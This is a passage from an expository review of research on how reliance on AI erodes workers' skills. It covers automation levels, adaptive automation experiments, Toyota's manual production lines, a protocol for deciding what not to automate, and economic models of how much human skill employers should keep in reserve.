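Most of this research measures decisions people make while the AI is present. Neither the meal experiment nor the studies of puzzles and AI-written plans tested whether a forcing function left people more skilled once the AI was gone. The Turkish students took their unaided exam in the same session as their practice, and Contractor and Reyes waited a week. None of these experiments shows how an interface affects unaided skill after months of use.

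Trattner describes a longer study by Rani and colleagues, in which people checked claims in conversation with an AI over four weeks. They judged claims better with its help, but their judgments before getting help did not detectably improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks. The study had no group without AI, so the decline may have had another cause, such as boredom.

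A judgment-first workflow may preserve skill because each initial judgment is a short piece of unaided practice, and the AI's answer gives immediate feedback, at least when it is right. Zhi and colleagues cite an experiment in mathematics education in which AI explanations improved test results most when students had tried the problems first. But people may learn to enter a hasty guess, such as "approve" every time, just to get to the AI's answer, and this exercises much less skill than working through a whole case.

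The recorded judgments would help an employer find out whether reviewers are losing skill, because they show what each reviewer thought about real cases before seeing the AI's answer. Once somebody has established the correct outcomes for a sample of these cases, the employer can calculate d′ over time and see whether it is falling. The sample must include cases in which the reviewer and the AI agreed, because both may have been wrong. A decline could also mean that reviewers had stopped trying, so the employer would need to test them occasionally without AI to find out which was the cause.

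To test whether the interface itself preserves skill, Trattner proposes randomly assigning people to see the AI's answer first, to see the evidence and judge it first, to practice without AI, or to do something unrelated. Some time later, everyone would judge new cases without AI. Suppose that after six months the evidence-first group caught 60% of errors, the practice group 70%, and the group that did something unrelated 50%, all with the same false-alarm rate. The interface would then have preserved some skill, but less than unaided practice did, and an employer who relied on it alone would still lose some of the staff's ability to catch errors.

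## Scaling back automation

Scaling back automation means permanently returning a task, or part of one, to people so that they gain or keep the skills it requires. It differs from AI-free shifts and quotas, which return work only briefly as practice, and from interfaces that ask people for their judgment first, which still leave the AI doing the work.

Employers also return automated work to people for reasons other than preserving their skills. A firm might rehire customer-service staff because its chatbot annoys customers, in which case it would have no reason to keep them if a better chatbot came along. If it had rehired them to preserve their competence, it would still have a reason to keep them, because a better chatbot would leave them with even less practice.

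The accounting firm AccComp permanently returned work to its accountants when it withdrew the depreciation software, but only to simplify its IT. If the firm had been trying to improve competence, it would have trained the accountants first and kept the software running for a while to catch what they missed.

### Stages and levels of automation

An employer doesn't have to return a whole task. A common scheme, which the US nuclear regulator uses in a review by the NRC of flexible automation, divides a task into four stages. An AI that handles insurance claims might do any of them:

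| Stage | What the AI does with a claim |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finds the policy, the invoices and the photographs |
| Analyzing it | Concludes that a burst pipe caused the damage |
| Choosing an action | Recommends paying €9,000 |
| Acting | Sends the payment |

Each stage can also have a higher or lower level of automation. When choosing an action, for example, the AI might list several options, recommend one, or go ahead unless a person objects in time.

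General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a control system with three settings. Operators can run the plant manually, let the system advise them while they carry out every action, or let it act by itself. If something abnormal happens, the system switches to manual. Operators who normally use the automatic setting therefore have to take over when the work is hardest, which is the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

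The reactor company NuScale planned to keep its operators more involved. Its system would monitor and analyze the concentration of boron, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and recommend a change when necessary. An operator would then accept, modify or reject the recommendation.

### When heavily automated systems fail

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine took over later stages of the task or did more within a stage. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and correlated the ranks. The correlations could range from −1, if results always got worse with more automation, to +1, if they always improved.

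| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help people while it worked and to leave them worse prepared when it failed. All three correlations were statistically significant, though the one involving awareness only just passed a lenient test.

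The losses were largest when machines went from analyzing information to choosing an action. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, more automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) but worse performance after the automation failed (−0.90). Onnasch's team suggests that people keep better track of a situation when they choose the action themselves. If so, an employer could let the AI keep collecting and analyzing evidence and give only the choice back to employees.

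The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. The results for the individual experiments imply that it comes from only two of the six experiments, both by Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, because the others did not measure how people coped with a breakdown. Ranks also show whether performance got worse, but not by how much. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex work, doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system.

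Other work supports keeping the final choice with people. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while pilots decided when to release the weapon. The pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task than under full automation. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) reviews research in which automating information gathering, and sometimes analysis, improved people's awareness, while automating the decision reduced it. The paper advises against full automation if workers must remain able to do the task manually.

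The meta-analysis measured how people coped with a breakdown, but it did not separate losing track of the situation from forgetting how to do the task. A 2008 experiment by Manzey's group, which the NRC describes, tested both deference and manual skill. Students worked on the group's simulated spacecraft by hand or with one of three aids. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended repairs, and the most automated one carried out the repairs once the student approved. Only students who used the most automated aid showed some evidence of lost manual skill, but students followed wrong advice about half the time with all three. Lowering the level of automation may therefore preserve a skill without making people more willing to question the machine.

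Returning decisions to workers may not be enough. AccComp's accountants had always chosen the depreciation method themselves, yet they lost the knowledge behind the entries that the software booked. To restore that knowledge, the firm would have had to return the bookkeeping to them.

### A spell of manual control

Adaptive automation systems move a task back and forth between person and machine during work. People take the task back only temporarily, but this lets researchers study the effects in controlled experiments.

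Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a temporary return to manual monitoring in a flight simulator. During three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The system missed some engine faults, and participants had to catch them. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been catching too few faults took over. The control groups left the monitoring to the automation throughout.

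*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of interim papers edited by Morrison (1993), gives detailed results from what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 participants who were not pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all groups caught about 35% of the faults that the automation missed. After the period of manual control, the two groups that could take over caught about 62%, compared with roughly 30% for people who had never taken over.

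The period of manual monitoring probably restored participants' attention rather than their skill. In an earlier experiment in the same collection, participants caught more than 75% of the faults when they monitored the engines by hand but only about 32% when they were backing up the automation. The drop appeared within about 20 minutes, too soon for people to have forgotten how to read an engine display. The benefit of manual monitoring also faded during the remaining sessions. Participants may have become more suspicious of the automation after dealing with engine faults themselves, but that would not be a gain in skill either.

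Pilots benefited too, although they caught more faults than other participants to begin with. In a further experiment, a second ten-minute spell kept detection above its original level. But frequent switching may do harm. In preliminary results from another experiment, performance worsened on all three applicable measures as the number of switches between manual and automatic steering rose from three to ten in 20 minutes. An office that tries this approach should therefore avoid interrupting people every few minutes.

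The NRC found no other study that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people handle failures, and called the support "quite limited." It also describes an experiment by Ryser (2003) that is closer to training. Trainees in a simulated chemical plant worked mainly by hand, mainly with high automation, or with a mixture of levels. Those who trained with the mixture understood the automation's role best. Newcomers may therefore learn more about the automation if they are given back some of the work rather than all of it.

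### Toyota's manual production lines

The Japan Times' *Gods edging out robots at Toyota facility* (2014) reported that Toyota was replacing some machines with people at plants across Japan so that workers would develop new skills and find ways to improve production. The program's leader, Mitsuru Kawai, had worked at the company for half a century and remembered when colleagues called the most experienced craftsmen "gods".

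Autoblog's *Toyota retires robots, replaces with humans* (2014) reports that Toyota set aside 100 workstations that had once held machines and used them to teach workers skills such as forging a crankshaft from scratch. Gray's *Replacing Robots with People at Toyota* recounts that Kawai had old equipment shipped from Brazil for another training line. Both are forms of retraining. But Kawai also told the NZ Herald that each of Toyota's factories in Japan now had several lines dedicated to manual work, which comes closer to scaling back automation.

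Toyota reported that at its Honsha plant, a production line was 96% shorter than three years earlier and crankshaft production wasted about 10% less material. Kawai also credited manual work with improving axle beams and cutting the cost of chassis parts. The figures for line length and waste don't measure what workers can do. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from manual work, since engineers may have made other changes over the same three years.

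The figures also don't measure how well workers can oversee the robots. Kawai wanted workers to understand forging well enough to "teach the machine", and someone with that knowledge might also be better at noticing a robot's mistakes. Toyota could have tested this by planting faulty parts among sound ones and comparing workers from the manual lines with colleagues who had worked only with robots.

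Toyota kept most of its automation, with 760 robots taking part in 96% of the production process at its Motomachi plant. An office could similarly automate most of its work but keep one team that prepares tax returns or contracts by hand, and have other employees join it for long periods. The team might also find faults in the process that nobody would notice while reading the AI's finished output.

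### Deciding what not to automate

Keeping a role is usually easier than rebuilding it. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) of Santander AI Lab argue for caution because an employer can automate a preserved role later, but may be unable to recover the knowledge it lost by automating too early. They propose a protocol for deciding whether to automate a role.

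One example is a team that sorts and prioritizes failures in a company's live computer systems. The protocol applies up to five questions to a role and stops at the first one the role fails. Each question after the first produces a risk score between 0 and 1, which must be below 0.70 for the role to pass.

1. *Does automation bring a large enough benefit?* It must save at least 15%. Automating this team would save 50%, so the assessment continues.
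2. *Would the company lose knowledge that is hard to write down or rebuild?* The team scores only 0.08, so it passes.
3. *Would the company become less able to cope with a failure?* The team scores 0.82 and fails. The protocol's verdict is to preserve the human role and review the decision every year.
4. *Could regulators object?* If the team had reached this question and failed, the verdict would have been "hybrid", in which AI does the work and a person supervises.
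5. *Would customers or staff lose trust?* A role that fails here becomes "augment", in which AI assists and a person decides.

If a role passes all five questions, the company can automate it only if its weighted average risk is below 0.60. At 0.60 or above, the verdict is again "hybrid". This threshold catches roles with several moderate risks, such as one that scores 0.65 on everything.

The 0.82 combines three measures. The team has no manual fallback and the company can tolerate only an hour's downtime, which gives a recovery risk of about 0.99. Five automated systems depend on the team, which gives the maximum of 1. The third measure concerns unfamiliar threats and the share of cases passed on to people. To produce the published total, it must be about 0.50:

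0.35 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 1 ≈ 0.82

If the company arranged a manual fallback, the score would fall to about 0.72, which is still too high. Removing one dependent system as well would lower it to about 0.66, and the team would pass. But the protocol records only whether a fallback exists, so a written plan lowers the score as much as a group of people who practice regularly. After automation, the people named in the plan could lose the skill to carry it out without any change in the score.

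The measure of unfamiliar threats also seems to work backwards. A role whose staff currently detect new threats scores about 0.17 lower on the third question than one whose staff do not. The lower score makes it easier to automate these roles, although their staff would seem to be the ones most worth keeping.

Another weakness of the "hybrid" verdict is that a person who supervises while AI does the work is in the position Bainbridge warned about. The protocol also gives an "automation debt" warning when AI does at least 80% of a process, measured by the time the steps take, unless the law requires human involvement in at least one step. In an example where granting a loan takes five equal steps, a legally required supervisor at one step is enough to cancel the warning, even though the legal requirement does not keep that supervisor competent.

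Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the protocol's weights and thresholds by consensus within their lab. They are comparing the protocol with the outcomes of past decisions but have no results yet. They also acknowledge that two analysts may score the same role differently, and that a company could adjust the thresholds to justify cutting costs. For now, the protocol is most useful as a list of questions to ask before eliminating a role. An employer that uses it should also ask who will be able to catch the AI's errors in three years, and how the employer will know.

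### Keeping AI to low-risk work

A simpler rule is to use AI only where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and to leave the rest to people. Managers can apply it without calculating scores. It also keeps experienced staff in practice on the work where their judgment matters most.

Singh and colleagues cite a related model by Dai and Singh (2025), in which doctors' judgments are biased toward the first opinion they see. Given that bias, AI works best in the model as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones. This is less strict than banning AI from high-risk work, because doctors still get its help, but only after forming a judgment.

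Limiting AI to low-risk work creates a problem for newcomers, who usually learn on that work. If AI handles every simple claim, a new claims handler has to start with disputed ones. An employer that adopts this limit would therefore need to reserve some simple cases for trainees, who could finish them before the AI checks the result.

Risk can also be hard to judge in advance. Depreciation must have looked like a safe task to automate at AccComp because the software rarely made errors, yet the accountants were legally responsible for the reports. A mistake that does little harm in one case may also do great harm when an AI repeats it in thousands of cases.

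### The price in errors now

The strongest argument against scaling back automation is that AI is often more accurate than the people who would replace it. Singh and colleagues mention Waymo's driverless cars, which crash less often than human drivers. Handing the driving back to people to keep them in practice would injure more passengers and pedestrians. AI-free practice causes similar harm, but permanently returning the work to people makes that harm permanent.

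Letting AI assist while a person decides can still have this drawback. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with AI often did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, especially when it was the AI. In a clinical trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave the AI's predictions too little weight. A person who makes the final decision can therefore add errors by rejecting good advice, even while gaining practice.

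Returning work to staff keeps them in practice, but it can cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose an insurer's AI makes a mistake in 1% of claims and its staff make one in 3%. Returning 1,000 claims a year to staff would cause 20 extra mistakes a year. Suppose also that once every five years a fault in the AI produces 200 wrong decisions. Staff who have kept in practice would catch 70% of these, and staff who haven't would catch 40%. Practice would then prevent 60 mistakes every five years, or 12 a year, which doesn't justify the 20 extra mistakes a year.

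The answer changes if the assumptions do:

| Change to the example | Extra mistakes per year | Mistakes prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 |
| The AI goes wrong every two years | 20 | 30 |
| The AI checks the staff's finished claims and catches half of their extra mistakes | 10 | 12 |

The comparison treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If mistakes made during an AI failure did twice as much damage as ordinary ones, preventing 12 of them would be worth as much as preventing 24 ordinary ones, and the insurer would have a case for returning the work even without the other changes. This could happen if customers reported ordinary mistakes quickly but nobody noticed the AI's failure for months.

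The most uncertain figure in this calculation is usually how much difference practice makes to detection, here 70% with practice against 40% without. Nobody has measured this for a lasting return of work from AI to people, so an employer would have to test staff without AI before the change and again some months later. If detection didn't improve, the change would have caused extra mistakes with no benefit.

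Even if returning live work to staff measurably improves their skills, it is not justified when they could gain the same skills from simulations and finished cases, where mistakes harm no one. Returning live work makes more sense when those methods fall short, for example when staff need a current understanding of particular clients, or when real cases vary more than a trainer can reproduce. The employer should then return only the stages that exercise the missing skill, and begin with people who are nearly as accurate as the AI, since they will make the fewest mistakes while practicing.

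People must also be able to use the skill when the AI fails. A claims handler can stop a suspicious payment and spend an hour on the file, so their practice may prevent losses. A remote supervisor with half a second to prevent a car crash probably can't react in time, however many hours they have spent driving.

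## Whether to repay the debt, how much skill to keep and who pays

Repaying cognitive debt means spending time and money on unaided work, training or other remedies so that people can again do, or at least check, what the AI does. This is worthwhile for a given task only if four claims are true: someone will have to step in when the AI fails, human skill will help them catch the failure, that skill fades or never forms without practice, and the harm it prevents outweighs the time and money spent keeping it. There is a serious objection to each claim, and for some tasks the objection is correct.

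### Four claims behind repayment

Singh and colleagues report that AI now generates about three-quarters of Google's new code, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. One objection to repaying cognitive debt is that AI will soon approve the code too. AI checkers keep improving and read far faster than any engineer. They may already be better reviewers for much routine work, so a firm that wants fewer errors this month should probably buy a better checker before it retrains anyone.

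Better checkers make failures rarer but do not eliminate them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, because agents work without step-by-step instructions. Meng adds that many firms use the same AI systems, so the same error can affect all of them at once. Even so, a firm that notices the failure and can postpone the work needs much less skill in reserve, because a person does not always have to take over.

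The case for keeping human skill is weakest where the AI is far better than its reviewers, who may add nothing or even make the result worse. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) gives data entry and standard letters as examples of work where full automation beats even a fully skilled worker in the long run. An employer can reasonably let such skills go. But a skill that adds nothing while the AI works may still be valuable when the AI fails, and people who are less accurate overall may catch errors it misses. The employer should therefore test trained and untrained reviewers on cases the AI got wrong. If the trained reviewers catch no more of these errors, the training is not working as a safeguard.

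Critics can also say that nobody has shown AI users losing their skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that surveys linking heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking do not establish a decline, because they compare different people at one moment. The two colonoscopy studies also disagree. This objection has some force for experienced staff, although skills fade without practice in many other kinds of work. It is much weaker for newcomers, who may never learn the skill. Caosun and Aral cite a study by Barcaui (2025) in which students who had used ChatGPT to learn remembered significantly less after 45 days than students who had not. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) also argues that firms are hiring fewer junior workers because AI does the routine work that used to train them.

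People may also adapt by learning other skills. A programmer who delegates routine coding might become better at designing systems or evaluating AI output, a possibility that Caosun and Aral's model leaves out. That would be a good exchange if the programmer could use the new skills to catch the same errors. The employer would have to test this too, because someone who designs systems but no longer reads code may miss a security hole in it.

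An employer also has to decide whether maintaining skills is worth the cost. One participant in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of how AI affects people's work, said, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Another asked what would happen when the AI failed "and we've forgotten how to think". The employer can weigh these concerns by comparing the cost of practice with the harm it prevents. Suppose an insurer has 20 claims handlers and each spends two days a quarter on training and unaided practice, a total of 160 days a year. If a day costs €400 in wages and lost output, the insurer pays €64,000 a year. If the AI fails badly once every five years, the practice has to prevent at least €320,000 of harm each time to cover its cost.

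These figures are invented. An employer can find the hours and wages in its own records, but it has to estimate how often the AI will fail and how much harm practiced staff would prevent. The economic models of this problem also use illustrative numbers, so they can explain why firms might keep too little skill but cannot be used to calculate how much a particular firm should spend.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

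Gan and Gan simulate an organization that chooses how much skill to maintain. It weighs the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors, all of which it bears itself. It knows how fast skill fades and how often its automated checker fails. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time on average, usually for several periods in a row. The table compares three versions of the organization that differ only in how good the checker is. Each starts after a long time without a checker failure.

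| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation, and no real organization has shown this pattern. The best checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it first fails, the staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organization with the weakest checker. Untrained people would catch about 13%.

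Extra skill makes less difference when detection is already high. Gan and Gan measure skill by how much it adds to the squared sensitivity index, d′. If the staff start with no training, one unit of skill raises detection from about 47% to 59% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% with the best. Skill would still be just as useful during a failure, but with the best checker it adds almost nothing the rest of the time, so the organization buys less of it.

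Nobody in the simulation is careless or shortsighted. Over many periods, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of all errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. The organization with the best checker does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0%. For most offices, the better checker would be a good purchase even with the weaker fallback. That could change if errors did more damage during failures. At the simulation's skill levels, the two organizations would suffer about equal harm if an error missed during a failure did nearly three times as much damage as one missed at other times.

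The result depends on the checker replacing some of what people contribute. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, so improving them need not reduce the incentive to train. Gan and Gan also assume that the organization notices the failure immediately and that new training helps from the next period. In the simulation, these assumptions let the organization with the best checker almost catch up within ten periods, but real training can take much longer.

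### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining people after the AI fails does not help with decisions they have to make before the training takes effect. The organization must already have a reserve of skill large enough to get through that period.

Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that begins when the AI fails first helps four periods later. Until then, the staff have to make the present decision and the next three with what they already know. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729, so it is too low after the first decision. To have 1 left for the last of the four decisions, they need to start with:

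1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

From there, skill falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1. In general, the starting level is the required level divided by s^(n − 1), where s is the share of skill that survives each period and n is the number of periods before training helps.

The same calculation can use detection rates. Suppose reviewers must catch at least 50% of errors, with 5% false alarms, and have the same untrained baseline as in Gan and Gan's simulation. Reviewers who catch exactly 50% when the AI fails will catch only about 41% by the fourth decision. To still catch 50% then, they have to start at about 60%. An employer that tests its staff against the 50% minimum will therefore discover only after the AI fails that they had no margin for this decline.

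An organization needs a smaller reserve of skill if it is already training people. If trainees who add 0.2 to the organization's skill finish one period after the AI fails, the starting requirement falls from 1.372 to about 1.15. The organization may also need less if checking by hand during the failure keeps staff in practice. It needs more if experienced staff leave, because it then loses skill through departures as well as forgetting.

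The 10% loss and the four periods are hypothetical, and a period could be a week or a quarter. To use the formula, an employer has to measure how fast its own staff lose the skill and how long trainees take to become useful.

### A minimum standard or the lowest expected cost

The calculation starts from a required level of skill. An organization could choose the level that minimizes the total expected cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. Or it could set a detection floor, a minimum share of errors that people must be able to catch without automated help.

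In a calculation of expected cost, a failure that becomes half as likely counts half as much, so the organization keeps less skill for it. A floor stays the same however unlikely the failure is. This can be wasteful, but nobody has to estimate the chance of an event that the organization may never have experienced.

Gan and Gan calculate the price of a 50% floor in their simulation. All three organizations start with the same amount of skill.

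| Checker | Lowest expected cost per period | Added cost of a 50% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 |

With the two weaker checkers, the organization would keep enough skill even without the floor. With the best checker, the floor raises the organization's cost by about 15%, to 0.807. That is still far below the cost of 1.203 with the intermediate checker, so the floor cancels only about a fifth of the saving from upgrading. At least in this example, an organization can have both the better checker and a reasonable fallback.

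Staff would need 3.4 times as much skill to catch 90% of errors without the checker as they need to catch 50%. A skill floor that high makes sense where a missed error could kill someone or do permanent damage, but it would be hard to justify for an office whose clients can report a mistake and get it corrected.

### Ways to need less skill

An organization can also protect itself in ways that need less human skill, such as running a second automated checker. This may be enough by itself if the checker keeps working and catches the relevant errors. But two checkers that rely on the same faulty reference material will make the same mistake, and two suppliers can fail on the same day.

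Reviewers can also become stricter while the checker is down. If the organization with the best checker accepts 20% false alarms instead of 5%, its staff catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5%. But they also hold up 200 of every 1,000 sound cases instead of 50, which an office may be able to tolerate for a week. Accepting more false alarms also cuts the skill staff need to meet a 90% floor by about half.

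The organization could also delay its decisions or suspend the service. If its software had crashed, AccComp could have put off most depreciation reports for a few days, but a hospital cannot put off emergency patients. Where waiting is safe, the required reserve may be small or zero, and paying for more would be a waste.

An organization can use stricter review, delay and suspension only once it knows that something is wrong. An outage is obvious, but an AI's plausible wrong answers may go unnoticed for months. The organization therefore needs reviewers or other checks that can detect such errors while everything seems normal.

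### When somebody else bears the harm

An organization has less reason to maintain skill if its clients or the public suffer most of the damage from errors. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organization that uses the intermediate checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When the checker first fails, staff at the first organization catch 23% of errors, compared with 50% at the second. An organization that bore less than about 3% of the harm would never pay for training.

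Liability can correct part of this by making the organization pay for more of the damage. But it cannot guarantee that staff will catch enough errors during a failure, because the organization whose staff caught only 21.5% already bore the full cost. If society wants people to catch at least half, it has to require that directly.

It also matters who is liable within the organization. AccComp's accountants answered for their reports, but its managers decided on software and training. Holding the accountants responsible gives them a reason to ask for practice time, which their managers can still refuse.

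Customers could give firms another reason to preserve their staff's skills. Gan and Gan mention a model by Andreas Bauer (2026) in which preserved human skill, together with liability, signals competence to clients who cannot judge an expert's work. An accounting firm might advertise that its staff pass tests without AI every year. This would work only if clients cared about the tests and could trust the results.

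### Managers who leave before the bill arrives

Caosun and Aral explain how a firm can lose skill even when everyone foresees it. In their model, AI raises output immediately, but each hour of AI use replaces an hour of practice. A worker who uses AI half the time eventually falls to half of their potential skill.

With the values used for one of the paper's graphs, a worker who plans about ten years ahead does best by using AI for an eighth of the work. Output at first rises about 11% above the worker's original level without AI. As skill declines, the gain shrinks to about 3.5% after three years and disappears after almost seven. Output finally settles about 1.6% below the original level, which Caosun and Aral call a steady-state loss. The decision can still be rational because the early gains outweigh the small later loss.

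AI use becomes an "augmentation trap" if it leaves workers worse off over their whole careers than they would have been without AI. In this model, workers who choose their own level of AI use never fall into the trap, since they could always have chosen none. They can fall into it when a manager chooses for them and expects to leave before the loss appears. In one example, a manager planning for three years has the worker use AI for 26% of the work, whereas a worker planning for ten years would choose 14%. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential instead of 86%. The firm's long-term owners can lose in the same way.

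*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument to a whole organization that replaces junior staff with AI. In every version of its model without an apprenticeship program, the manager's savings are more than ten times the measurable cost of losing adaptable staff. The accounts record the wage savings but not the lost ability.

Caosun and Aral propose tying part of a manager's pay to what their staff can do several years later, much as companies delay share awards or reserve the right to take back bonuses. The firm would need to test staff regularly without AI. Managers would have a reason to make these tests easy, so someone else should run them.

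The model's central assumption, that AI use always reduces skill, does not hold in every case. Senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant, for example, later did better without it than colleagues who had not used it. Caosun and Aral accept that their results apply only where AI replaces thinking. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) likewise finds that AI use and skill loss reinforce each other less if people keep practicing while they use AI, and that assistance that supports learning could reverse the effect. The trap is therefore a risk of some ways of using AI, and an employer may be able to avoid it by changing how people work.

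The model also holds the AI's usefulness fixed, although AI has improved quickly. A better AI can move a task from the trap into the group where full automation is best, so a firm might prefer to wait before paying for training. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) describes a risk of waiting. In that model, people copy more successful colleagues and lose skill as they rely on AI. If AI is temporarily cheap, they can remain dependent on it after prices return to normal, because they can no longer do the work as well without it.

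### Skill that leaves with the worker

Employers may hesitate to pay for skills that staff can take to a competitor. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive labor market would not pay for training in fully portable skills, since a trained worker could demand a higher wage or leave. Workers would instead pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learned.

Singh and colleagues apply this problem to AI by modelling a firm that decides how much to involve workers who perform worse than the AI. Involving them lowers output now but builds the skill they need when the AI fails. If workers cannot leave, the firm tries to make everyone just good enough to step in. It involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise least as they improve.

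Competition for workers can reverse this pattern. If all firms pay the same wage for the same skill, ambitious workers prefer the job that teaches them more. Firms then have a reason to involve workers who are only slightly worse than the AI, because involving them reduces output the least and extra skill raises their future wages the most. At AccComp, the need for a fallback would have been a reason to train Amy and Mary, the least skilled, while competition for staff would have been a reason to train the more experienced Sue.

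When workers care little about what a job will teach them, firms invest less in training than they would if nobody could leave, as Becker predicted. Two identical firms may also end up in different roles. In one example, a firm that trains its workers earns 7.465 per worker, while a rival that trains nobody and hires from the same pool earns 7.732. Not every firm can follow the rival's strategy, because the pool would soon run out of trained workers.

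Singh and colleagues report similar results when firms can also offer bonuses, so the assumption of equal wages matters less than it seems. Three other assumptions are more doubtful. The first is that workers who are less accurate than the AI improve output only when the AI fails. In Gan and Gan's model, people also catch errors while the checker is working. Singh's model therefore understates the value to firms of training people who notice different errors from the AI.

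In the model, workers who are as good as the AI also never lose skill, so it leaves out the loss of expertise that most concerns experienced professionals. People in the model learn fastest when the AI fails half the time, because they learn both from seeing it work and from working without it. When it fails 1% of the time, they learn about 25 times more slowly. This may be true of learning from ordinary work, but an employer can provide practice through simulations and finished cases however reliable the AI is.

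Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI, according to Singh and colleagues. They also cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. But leaders who notice the problem may still wait for other firms to train the experts they hope to hire.

How portable a skill is can help decide who should pay for it. Knowledge of a firm's own software or its clients' files is worth little elsewhere, so the firm has good reason to pay. General accounting or programming skill also benefits the worker and future employers. An employer may therefore want to share the cost with the worker, a professional body or other firms, though beginners can contribute only if somebody hires them first.

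### Taxing AI use

Meng identifies three harms that spread beyond any one employer and that people ignore when they decide how much to use AI. Heavy reliance on AI makes a widespread failure more likely and more damaging. It reduces the number of people who can check shared knowledge and train the next generation. It also raises the output that employers expect from everyone, which pushes others to rely on AI as well.

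In the model, periods without failures make this worse, because people lower their estimate of the risk and use more AI while the actual risk grows. After a failure, pressure for output may lead them to use even more AI to repair the damage.

Meng proposes a tax on AI use that would rise with the ratio of society's cognitive debt to its unaided skill. The tax would increase during quiet periods, when people feel safest. Other proposals include professional exams without AI, limits on any one AI system's market share, and a "cognitive reserve requirement", a minimum ratio of skill to debt modeled on the capital that banks must hold.

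The case for the tax depends on several assumptions that Meng does not test. In the basic model, a person with no skill produces nothing even with AI, although current AI agents can complete many tasks for people who could not do them alone. The prediction that skilled people will eventually fall behind less skilled ones depends on this assumption, but Meng shows that most of the results, including excessive AI use, hold without it.

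Meng also assumes that debt grows faster than skill decays, but gives no measurements of either rate. The danger rises in the model because of this difference. Meng's third assumption is that AI gets worse as people rely on it more, partly because developers train new models on AI-generated text. So far, AI has improved as its use has spread. That weakens one reason to expect a crisis, but in Meng's model better AI also leads people to rely on it more.

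Even if the model were right, the tax would be hard to design. Meng suggests using the share of work done with AI as a rough measure of debt. But a tax on all AI use would also fall on tutoring, which adds no debt by Meng's own definition, and on data entry that nobody needs to do by hand. It would also discourage people from using AI that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Meng says it is an open question whether the loss of skill is large enough to matter. Unaided exams in a few high-risk professions would help answer it, and a government could use the results to decide which skills, if any, are worth protecting with a tax.
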